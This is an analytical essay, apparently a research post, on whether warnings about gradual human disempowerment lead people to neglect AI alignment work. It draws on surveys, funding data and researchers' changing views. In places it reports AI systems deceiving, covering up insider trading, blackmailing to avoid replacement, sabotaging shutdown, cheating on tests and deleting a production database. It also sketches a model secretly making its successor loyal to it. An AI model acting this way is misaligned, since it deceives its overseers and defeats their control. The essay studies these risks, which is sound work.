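*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that combined the two risks in one question. The 89 respondents were attending a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause "extinction or severe disempowerment" rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Someone who became more worried about takeover and less worried about gradual disempowerment could have given the same answer both times.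 Among people new to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, but the pattern suggests that a misleading sentence is most likely to affect newcomers.

### The geoengineering parallel

Climate researchers have had a similar argument about geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counteract warming, for instance by reflecting sunlight into space. Some fear that people who hear about it will think the problem is under control and lose interest in cutting emissions. They call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a shopkeeper who is fully insured against theft may take less care over locking up.

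The worry that geoengineering will make people less willing to cut emissions is a closer parallel than the headline experiments, because the feared cause of neglect is reassurance. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, tested whether this happens with 610 British adults. All of them read a factsheet about climate change that presented geoengineering as a possible response. For one group, it ended with a fictional scientist warning that geoengineering would distract people from cutting emissions, and for another, with the scientist saying it was great because nobody would have to change their behaviour. A third group read a neutral description.

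The participants then said whether knowing about geoengineering made them less inclined to change their own behaviour. Which quotation they had read made no significant difference to their answers, but those who had read the warning were slightly more likely to think that *other* people would lose motivation. If readers of gradual disempowerment papers respond the same way, warning them that the papers distract people from alignment could lead them to believe that others are being distracted, even if hardly anyone is.

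Some participants did say their own motivation would fall. They tended to be wealthier, more sceptical about climate change and more concerned with personal status and success. A group like this may not show up in an average. Similarly, readers who already suspected that worries about rogue AI were overblown might be the most likely to take writing about gradual disempowerment to mean that alignment is solved.

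The experiment can't show how hearing about geoengineering affects people, because every group heard about it. It also relied on people to know what had influenced them. Corner and Pidgeon mention an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues that did have a comparison group. In that experiment, people who learned about geoengineering became slightly *more* concerned about climate change. In earlier British focus groups, several people said they would do more to cut their own emissions if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering. They may have reasoned that a problem that calls for such drastic measures must be serious.

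The comparison with alignment is still imperfect. The factsheet described geoengineering, a proposed remedy, at some length, whereas the phrase "even if alignment is solved" mentions a remedy only in passing, to explain why it won't be enough. A passing mention should reassure readers less, though they are also less likely to question it.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would use one article about gradual disempowerment in three versions, identical except for a single sentence.

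- **Version A:** "Humans may lose control even if alignment is solved."
- **Version B:** "Alignment is unsolved, and even solving it would not be enough to keep humans in control."
- **Version C:** "Humans may lose control gradually."

All three would explain in the same words what alignment is, since many readers won't know.

Version C is included because a difference between A and B alone would be ambiguous. The wording of A might mislead readers into thinking alignment is closer to being solved, or the extra clause in B might make readers think it is further away. If A's readers are more optimistic than C's, the "even if" wording is misleading people. If A's and C's readers are equally optimistic and only B's are less so, the wording is harmless and the extra clause simply adds useful information.

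Soon after reading the article, readers would answer the most important question, "How likely is it that AI developers already have a reliable way to make their most capable systems do what they intend?" A second question would be about the next ten years. The rest could usefully follow the survey described in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which people said how far they agreed with statements about humans losing control to AI and, separately, how well testing could prevent harm. Separate questions matter because a reader could become both more worried about losing control and more confident in the technical work.

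Participants would next rate the importance of alignment research on its own and say whether governments should spend more or less on it. Beliefs about AI risk are poor predictors of these answers. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported the same AI safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The researchers could also give each person a small bonus to keep or donate to alignment research, to research on gradual disempowerment or to an unrelated charity. Because participants could keep the money or give it to the unrelated charity, donations to both kinds of AI research could rise together.

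The exact wording would need a trial run. A reader of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll on arguments for AI risk, noticed that adding counterarguments "dramatically reverses the sign" of the effect. Short additions to a text, including the caveat in version B, can evidently affect readers more than the writer expects.

The experiment would have to be large because the effect is probably small. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI about their own lives under different policy futures. This changed their attitudes to policy by 0.10 to 0.67 standard deviations, depending on the topic and what the comparison group did. Altering one sentence in an article will probably have a smaller effect than most of these, so 0.1 standard deviations is a sensible effect size to try to detect. That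 would be 2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100 if people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.960 comes from using the conventional 5% threshold and the 0.842 from wanting 80% power, which means finding a real effect of that size four times out of five. With d = 0.1, this gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group and 4,710 for all three versions. An effect half as large would need four times as many. If Hoes and Gilardi divided their samples evenly, they had 750 people per group in Studies 1 and 2 and 1,200 in Study 3, which is somewhat too few to detect an effect of 0.1 reliably.

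With 1,570 participants per group, a null result would also be informative. If average responses to two versions were equal, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to +0.07 standard deviations, so the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.1. They should name the question about developers' present methods as the main outcome in advance. If they wanted to test belief and funding equally, they would need about 1,900 participants per group after a simple adjustment for two tests.

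Running the experiment on researchers would be much harder, though possible in principle. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings and asked about their beliefs before and afterwards. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, or about 28 for each reading. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. At the same response rate, filling three groups of 1,570 would take about 46,000 invitations. A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or knew of it only by name, which suggests that even some specialists could misread the slogan.

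## The public argument that distant AI risks distract from present ones

Hoes and Gilardi tested a complaint that became common in 2023. That spring OpenAI released GPT-4, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June the editors of *Nature* responded with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes them as calling such talk "a magician's sleight of hand" that helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation.

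Other critics said much the same. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who saw warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted more attention for known problems, such as misinformation, biased outputs and loss of privacy.

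Few critics explained how the diversion was supposed to work, but Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* did. It argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people copy one another in deciding where to direct it, so a frightening new topic could pull a whole society's attention in one direction.

In this dispute, alignment research was one of the supposed distractions, not the subject that people were neglecting.

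Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that people should discuss both kinds of danger. Price agreed, and added that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that principle, moving some attention to extinction might be sensible, just as a hospital might sensibly move a doctor from treating sprained ankles to treating heart attacks. So people who disagree about how likely extinction is will also disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree on where the attention went.

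### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the complaint as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

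The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. The extra money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Executives were prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives had long influenced policy without warning that their products might destroy humanity.

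The evidence about companies and politicians is more anecdotal. Google withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so it evidently still worried about present harms. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians weren't preoccupied with the future. But legislators had to write, debate and pass the vetoed bill, and they could have spent that time on something else.

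Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs remain. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does little good. One coauthor works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models, so the group isn't entirely neutral. They take existential risk to mean human extinction, so their conclusion doesn't cover a future in which people survive but have no influence.

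They also examine an argument that comes closer to gradual disempowerment. Some critics expect severe harm from AI to build up slowly, without superintelligence, as existing problems get worse and people use AI to carry out bad decisions. On this view, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and greed. These critics argue that society already has good reasons to restrain those failings, so it has little need to spend much on takeover scenarios.

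Anyone who accepted this argument would be using a slow danger as a reason to neglect a sudden one. They would only have to believe that preventing human mistakes would be enough, not that alignment is solved. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study AI takeover to find out which mistakes matter, and that the critics haven't shown why society can't do both.

### What happened to present-day concerns after 2023

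Swoboda and colleagues took much of their evidence from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. In late 2023, Grunewald checked whether present-day concerns had received less attention since the alarm about extinction. Grunewald admitted being closer to the side worried about existential risk.

The main American policy of the period was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fitted the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk. Grunewald thought this was natural at an international meeting, because countries can address many present harms alone.

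Grunewald then used Google search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations and searches about AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by an estimated 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4.

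Groups that work on present harms were also raising more money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for Gebru's research institute rose by about two-thirds. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no deadline.

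These trends can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story, and interest in almost everything related to AI was growing. If Ford would otherwise have given the League $600,000 a year, for example, the talk cost the League over $150,000 a year, even though Ford's yearly support nearly quadrupled.

Grunewald's analysis of searches tried to control for general interest in AI. But it assumed that no other hidden cause affected interest in both existential risk and the other topics, and a single big news story could easily affect both. It also implied, implausibly, that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Christiano. Grunewald called the search evidence weak. A better study would compare similar funders or countries with different exposure to the extinction debate.

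### Agendas and budgets

Concern about distant AI risks may also distract institutions without changing individuals' opinions. A minister may worry about both biased hiring software and extinction but have time for only one bill this year. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the headline experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but point out that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms.

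The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has since said publicly that it was wrong. He also doesn't think it holds for the campaigns that shape policy. He thinks campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued that worries about AI are usually complements in the economic sense, meaning that concern about one risk tends to increase concern about others. Someone who learns that AI systems can deceive their developers may find it easier to believe that AI could also damage democracy. Mowshowitz added that measures against existential risks and everyday harms mostly help each other or do no damage, but accepted that anyone with a fixed pool of money has to choose between them.

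Some remedies do conflict, as Mowshowitz warned. For instance, giving everyone access to powerful models might stop one company from monopolising them but make a misaligned model impossible to recall. The remedies for misalignment and gradual disempowerment are mostly more compatible, since keeping people in important jobs also limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. But reliable AI is easier to sell, so progress on alignment could speed up the replacement of workers.

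One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought, without giving figures, that addressing the risk of superintelligence would help people deal with AI's present harms more than the reverse. Halting the development of superintelligence would give people more time to deal with those harms, but people who saw a present harm as the real problem might draw money and talent away from alignment research.

Experts can consider present and future dangers together, but they still have to rank them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts rated false information among the five most severe, alongside dangerous AI capabilities and extreme concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues wanted to help organisations with limited resources decide what to tackle first. Even if worrying about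 one risk makes people worry more about another, an organisation with a limited budget may have to fund work on one at the expense of the other.

### People and money in alignment and gradual disempowerment

If writing about gradual disempowerment had drawn many researchers out of alignment, many of them should now be studying gradual disempowerment. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical figure includes security and testing as well as alignment.

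80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on alignment and control (limiting what an AI could do if it were misaligned). For many other AI risks, it puts the number "in the tens", but it doesn't specify whether gradual disempowerment is one of them.

No one seems to have counted the people who work on gradual disempowerment, so the table below gives a generous estimate. The 80,000 Hours profile of the problem lists four organisations where people might be able to do relevant research. The table shows their staff numbers from the 2025 count and adds Krueger's research group.

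| Organisation | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the 2025 paper | 5 |
| Forethought | 8 |
| Rethink Priorities | 5 |
| Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) | 15 |
| Krueger's research group | 15 |
| Total | 48 |

The total is about 8% of the 620 people the analysis counted as active in technical AI safety. The true share is probably much smaller, because most of these organisations do a lot of other work. Coefficient Giving, for instance, is mainly a funder. The table also leaves out people elsewhere, such as Duvenaud in Toronto, but so does the count of technical workers. One commenter thought the 620 excluded many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations.

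Even if all 48 had come from technical safety, the field would have replaced them in about six months. Its technical workforce was growing by about 21% a year, or roughly 100 people, according to the analysis. Gradual disempowerment therefore can't have directly drawn away much of the alignment workforce by September 2025, when the count ends. But that was only eight months after the paper came out, and there seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

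The funding figures are more recent but less useful. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026, gives amounts totaling about $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Many of the amounts are guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The bulletin doesn't separate alignment from policy, biosecurity or other work, and it has no figure for gradual disempowerment.

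UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs an alignment research programme that has £27 million in total support and has made its first 60 awards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, runs on a $36 million grant.

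No published grant for gradual disempowerment seems to come close to these, but we can't calculate its share of the funding without a total. The claim that it is a small fraction of alignment work is therefore based on the number of people working on each. Overall funding is expected to more than triple in a year, so gradual disempowerment could receive much more money without alignment receiving less.

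The warning could still affect alignment by influencing people who haven't yet chosen what to work on. If technical safety would otherwise gain about 100 people a year, and articles about gradual disempowerment persuade 20 of those people to work on something else, the field's growth falls by a fifth even if no one leaves. Other people drawn to work on gradual disempowerment would be no loss to alignment, since the 80,000 Hours profile also suggests the work for people with backgrounds in subjects such as history, sociology and political science.

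Funders could have a larger effect. If they moved 2% of the money expected in 2026, that would be $36 million, as much as Redwood's grant. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total, so a few of its staff could do more harm by misreading the warning than thousands of newspaper readers could. There is no evidence that they have. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, including 226 for AI safety in 2025, so someone could sort several years of them by subject and see whether alignment's share fell after January 2025. If it did, they would still need to find out why, perhaps by asking the grantmakers.

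## Researchers who concluded that alignment is nearly handled

Two researchers have publicly explained why they became much less worried about alignment. Their explanations can help show whether writing about later risks changed their minds, whereas staff counts and grant totals don't show why someone stops working on alignment.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied the inner workings of neural networks at Redwood Research and then at FAR.AI. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI systems under human control. He thought current strategies would be enough.

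David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), used to put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 40–50%. In January 2026 he lowered it to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Using the midpoint of each range, the odds of extinction fell from about 0.82 (45/55) to about 0.07 (6.5/93.5). To justify a change that large, the evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely if AI does not cause extinction as if it does.

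Neither of them left the field altogether. *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a short biography from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes him as an independent researcher working on "self-alignment". Dalrymple, known online as davidad, still calls a 5–8% risk "unacceptable" in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a conversation from early 2026. His ARIA programme is building tools that AI agents could use to produce software and hardware with mathematical proofs of correctness.

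### Why alignment began to look easier

In a late 2025 forum post, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argued that AI systems were learning to do what their developers intend. He was "fairly convinced" of this, though not certain.

Garriga-Alonso's main reason was that language models learn from human writing. An older system such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone could teach such a system human values. A language model reads an enormous amount of text before its developers train it to do anything in particular, so by then it has learned a good deal about what people consider right and wrong. He thinks later training quickly pushes it towards good behaviour.

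Dalrymple reasons similarly. He thinks very few of the minds that someone could build would develop good values if left to improve themselves, but that human literature contains enough information to pick those few out, so a model trained on it starts near them. He still regards AlphaZero, another system that learned games from scratch, as proof that a machine can be strategically brilliant and have no morals.

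Garriga-Alonso also argued that developers can recover from mistakes. Engineers learn from a collapsed bridge and build the next one better, and AI companies can do the same with a badly behaved model. This works only if no model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else before people can correct it. He thought such an advantage unlikely, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than the ones before. Each aligned model could also help supervise its slightly cleverer successor.

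Most of his evidence came from tests of models. In one, by Apollo Research, a trading agent powered by ChatGPT received an illegal tip about a merger while its managers stressed that they were all counting on it. The agent bought the shares and covered it up. Garriga-Alonso thought the agent had correctly guessed what its managers wanted. The rate of this kind of behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. That does look like a system trying to follow intentions, but it is less reassuring for an employer who hasn't anticipated every crime the system might commit.

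In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then trained a model to pass it. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso was surprised that the model apparently hadn't learned to fool the detector instead. He had also seen less reward hacking than he expected, and it seemed to fall further with each new release. Models do much of their reasoning in writing, and he had never seen one write down a plan to take over the world. He didn't think they were clever enough to hide such a plan unless somebody trained them to.

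Readers disputed several of these points. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones, then asked for real ones and received more inventions. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same file, the free version told him it couldn't read the document. A paid version gave him quotations that were in the document, but it had found them elsewhere and hadn't mentioned that it couldn't read the file. He agreed that it should have told him, but thought this was closer to incompetence than to deceit. Another reader pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5, a new model at the time, cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when it was told to say if a task was impossible.

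In the most important objection, the reader suggested that a model might show no interest in power until it was capable enough for power to be useful, just as a chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to recognise them. Garriga-Alonso replied that models' training data covers this idea thoroughly and that models talk freely about other bad behaviour, so one that wanted power should have mentioned it by now. But after looking through a study of models that resist being shut down, he accepted that some of the results were meaningful. In one test, Grok 4 sabotaged its own shutdown almost every time. Garriga-Alonso later withdrew a remark defending insider trading, calling it "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post".

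### Optimism first, other risks second

Garriga-Alonso spends most of his post arguing that models behave well. He then asks what people should work on next, with "some space freed by classic alignment worries". If writing about gradual disempowerment had misled him, he would probably have started from the later risks and simply assumed that alignment was solved.

His list includes animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, preventing anyone from becoming "God-Emperor Forever", and how people will find meaning without work. He mentions gradual disempowerment only in brackets, as one of two examples of how economic incentives could destroy everything of value. Such a brief mention suggests that the idea did not change his career.

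Garriga-Alonso had evidently heard of gradual disempowerment before he wrote the post, so it could have influenced him without his noticing. A person who is tired of a problem has a motive to believe that it is finished. Wanting to keep working on a problem can also bias someone, as with the alignment researcher who felt an impulse to dismiss gradual disempowerment in order to carry on with alignment. Garriga-Alonso himself raises a third possibility, that people who work on a problem have an incentive to exaggerate it.

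Garriga-Alonso doesn't seem to have moved to gradual disempowerment. In his description of the research he offers to supervise at MATS (*Adrià Garriga-Alonso*), he writes that alignment is solved for current models. His reason for thinking they are basically aligned is "Have you talked to them? They're really nice." He thinks the danger has shifted to "good old human conflict", so he is interested in technology that helps rivals cooperate, such as ways of checking what a data centre is being used for. He also wants people to work on aligning future models, including models that direct their own learning.

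Dalrymple also talked to LLMs, at much greater length. He was relaxed about AI risk until 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and convinced him that dangerous abilities could develop without any wisdom. In a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, who wants AI development to slow down, he says his old confidence returned over the past year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". In *Dialogue*, he describes this confidence as a prediction that models have grasped what it means to be good, and admits that existing benchmarks don't measure whether they have very well.

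The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment came out early enough to have influenced Dalrymple, but its argument would have had little appeal for him because he doesn't share its aim. He told his interviewer, who uses the name Vals, that keeping recognisably human systems in control of the long-term future is an "anti-goal". So optimism about alignment didn't lead him to worry about the slow loss of human influence, and if anything, he worries about it less than most people do.

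Dalrymple also means something unusual by an aligned AI. He wants models to be able to revise their values, even against their creators' opinions. A model that satisfies him could alarm Garriga-Alonso, and vice versa. Someone who hears only that two experts now think alignment is much easier could assume that they agree on what has become easier.

Some people worry more about these researchers' shared source of evidence than about their conclusion. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov writes that either the models have fooled Dalrymple, which would be a very bad sign, or he is right and "Alignment researchers can go home". Other readers suggested a less sinister explanation, that people who spend thousands of hours with something tend to grow fond of it and judge it kindly. Dalrymple is aware of the danger and thinks some people should avoid language models entirely so they can give an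 independent opinion. He also says that models still try to deceive him in subtle ways every day. He blames this on crude training methods, which he expects better ones to replace.

Pleasant conversations with a model are probably not twelve times as likely in a safe world as in a fatal one. A model with good values would be pleasant to talk to, but so would one that had learned to please people or one whose values would change with further training. Dalrymple has other arguments, including experiments in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it behave worse in general, which he takes as a sign that good behaviour might spread in the same way. Alfour, who has also trained many models, gave those experiments almost no weight.

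Dalrymple's optimism has affected his view of policy more than his choice of work. He now thinks it would be good for AI systems to take a larger part in improving themselves, because this would bring them closer to good values faster. He would have preferred a pause in 2023, but believes freely available models are now so close to dangerous abilities that well-behaved superintelligence is needed quickly as a defence. If he is wrong and others take his advice, alignment researchers would have less time, which may matter more than losing one colleague.

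Other people do seem to have turned to gradual disempowerment because they were optimistic about alignment. One forum user expects enough progress on alignment to avoid extinction and therefore focuses more on gradual disempowerment, which the user considers neglected and extremely hard to prevent. Attendees at an AI safety summit broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI, such as permanent authoritarian rule, deserve far more attention, although they disagreed about how well alignment was going. So people can want more work on what comes after alignment without believing that alignment is finished.

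Researchers can become more optimistic about alignment and still want more work on it. *How hard a problem is alignment?* describes growing hope because of how language models turned out, but gives a guess that the job is only 10–20% done and calls for the field to grow at more than twice its present rate.

### Models beyond human ability

Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, agrees with much of the good news. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo. Companies were training models much more heavily by trial and error, and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on tests and were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. By the end of the year, Leike thought the memo had been too pessimistic.

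In Anthropic's best measure of alignment, an AI auditor puts the model into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model then judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 model was much better aligned than its May models, and its November model was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well. Blackmail and similar behaviour in Anthropic's own tests fell to almost nothing after fairly simple additions to the training data.

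A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. Leike's team found a set of training data that had made one model especially likely to notice tests, and removed that data. The model then noticed tests less often and behaved better, so Leike thinks awareness of testing explains only a small part of the improvement, but he calls the measure very imperfect.

Leike's main reservation is that researchers have been doing alignment "on easy mode". They can still read what a model has done and tell whether it was good. Once a model is far more capable than they are, they will have to improve its scores on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. Leike considers this the hard part of the problem and says it is unsolved. He wrote this in January 2026, and models have become much more capable since then, so the easy period may end soon.

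Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, grants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned". Garriga-Alonso replied to him that Anthropic's researchers should keep going, but that "the rest of us should go do something else". He added that everyone would be in terrible shape if they all stopped, so his advice depends on other people not following it.

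Hubinger answered that a misaligned model wouldn't need the power to take over the world. Companies will use each model to help design the next, and a misaligned one could quietly make its successor loyal to it and leave the takeover to a later generation. Reversing the results of a few experiments might be enough. Hubinger also expected the gap between successive models to widen, making it harder for each model to supervise the next. Another researcher disputed that the gap would widen, because it has stayed roughly constant on several common measures.

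Some invented numbers show why the disagreement matters. Suppose one generation of models in ten is misaligned, and people notice and fix the problem nine times out of ten. Each generation then carries a 1% risk of an uncorrected failure, and the chance of at least one over 20 generations is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If people notice only half of the failures because the models have become too hard to check, the risk per generation rises to 5% and the total to about 64%, even though the models are misaligned no more often. Garriga-Alonso's case for repeated correction therefore relies on people continuing to notice failures.

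Ryan Greenblatt has argued that cheap, solved alignment would prevent most gradual disempowerment, but he doesn't think anyone has solved it. He told Transformer that the basic methods of using AI to supervise AI have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. He believes that a serious effort, with international coordination and much more investment, could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%, and that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. If so, a widespread belief that alignment is nearly handled could increase the risk by leading people to try less hard.

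Leike says, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." He does think there is a practical route, because researchers don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they can first build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Claude already writes nearly all of his team's research code. One reader objected that many copies of one model would make the same subtle mistakes, which science normally catches because different groups work independently.

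### How well models behave in practice

In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argued that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the greater harm they could do.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became better aligned at around the same time. Before that, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. Anthropic removed most of the deception before releasing the model, as Garriga-Alonso's argument about repeated correction would predict. Even so, a new model can start out worse than the last one, and someone has to notice the problem before it can be corrected.

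Failures outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Around the end of April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a user's production database, which holds the live data a service depends on. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. A commenter in the discussion Vendrov started quoted the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy and hadn't checked.

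Janus, who has also spent a great deal of time with these models, thought the agent had done it on purpose because it was "angry and hurt". Carelessness seems a simpler explanation, and it is close to Garriga-Alonso's view of the invented quotations. The agent's own account can't settle the matter, since models can invent reasons as well as quotations. The case shows that an agent can do real damage outside a test, but not how common such failures are, because that would require knowing how many tasks agents finish without trouble.

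One commenter on the forum post *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* thought the good news made AI-run alignment research look viable but didn't show that alignment would happen by default, a narrower conclusion than Garriga-Alonso's. Another commenter expected most of the risk to come from overwhelming superintelligence, built only a few years after the first AI systems that transform the economy.

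## How authors have tried to keep the two risks apart

Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple became optimistic about alignment mainly by testing AI models and talking to them, so more careful writing about gradual disempowerment probably wouldn't have changed their minds. It could make more difference to newcomers, who may have no information beyond the article they are reading.

People who write about gradual disempowerment have tried to warn of it without making alignment sound finished or optional. Some say which research needs funding. Others choose a name that places the new problem beside alignment, put the dangers in order, or explain how one leads to the other. No one seems to have tested whether these methods work on readers. A rough substitute is to ask whether a reader who believed every word could still conclude that alignment is solved or unimportant, or that money and work should move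 away from it.

### Saying what needs money

In a forum reply about the paper, Duvenaud wrote that the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control, was "still under-funded in absolute terms". He also called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", meaning that it had fewer projects ready for people to start.

The words "in absolute terms" matter because a field can be short of money without being the most neglected. Suppose alignment research receives £100 million and could use £300 million well, while research on gradual disempowerment receives £1 million and could use £10 million. Gradual disempowerment is more neglected, since it has a tenth of what it could use and alignment has a third. But alignment is still £200 million short, and moving £9 million from it to gradual disempowerment would increase that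 shortfall to £209 million.

Duvenaud said much the same in his August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had worked at Anthropic on the usual kind of loss of control and was "still very worried" about it. He said that research on it was "still massively underinvested in", and that aligning a whole civilisation was even more so in relative terms, though much harder to make progress on. He also qualified the claim that aligning civilisation is neglected, since nobody is against better institutions and plenty of people already want them. But he thought that few were working out how to design institutions with the help of language models, or for a future in which the stakes are this high.

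Someone who believes Duvenaud that alignment needs massive investment has little reason to move money out of it, and would find it hard to think the problem solved or unimportant. But statements about funding go out of date. By one estimate, money for AI safety will have more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. Alignment may still be underfunded, but a writer who repeats Duvenaud's remark in late 2026 should check whether it still holds.

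### Names and categories

In the same forum discussion, Duvenaud called the misalignment of our civilisation "possibly a second alignment problem that we'll have to solve". He evidently meant a problem in addition to AI alignment, which would still need to be solved. But a reader who took "second" to mean "next" would think that AI alignment had already been dealt with.

The name could also attract alignment researchers to the new problem by making it sound like their own, even though Duvenaud suspects that it needs somewhat different skills. He also suggests that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the alignment problem, which is hard to reconcile with the words "even if alignment is solved". If it is a subset, alignment is not solved until gradual disempowerment is no longer possible, so the phrase contradicts itself. The phrase makes sense only if the two problems are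 at least partly separate.

Davidson avoids the difficulty by not treating gradual disempowerment as a separate risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls it "a useful lens" on misalignment and power concentration. Anyone who accepts this can't use gradual disempowerment as a reason to neglect alignment, because understanding misalignment is a large part of the lens's purpose. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose their influence to AI that does what its operators want, Davidson's description leaves out the case they wanted to point out.

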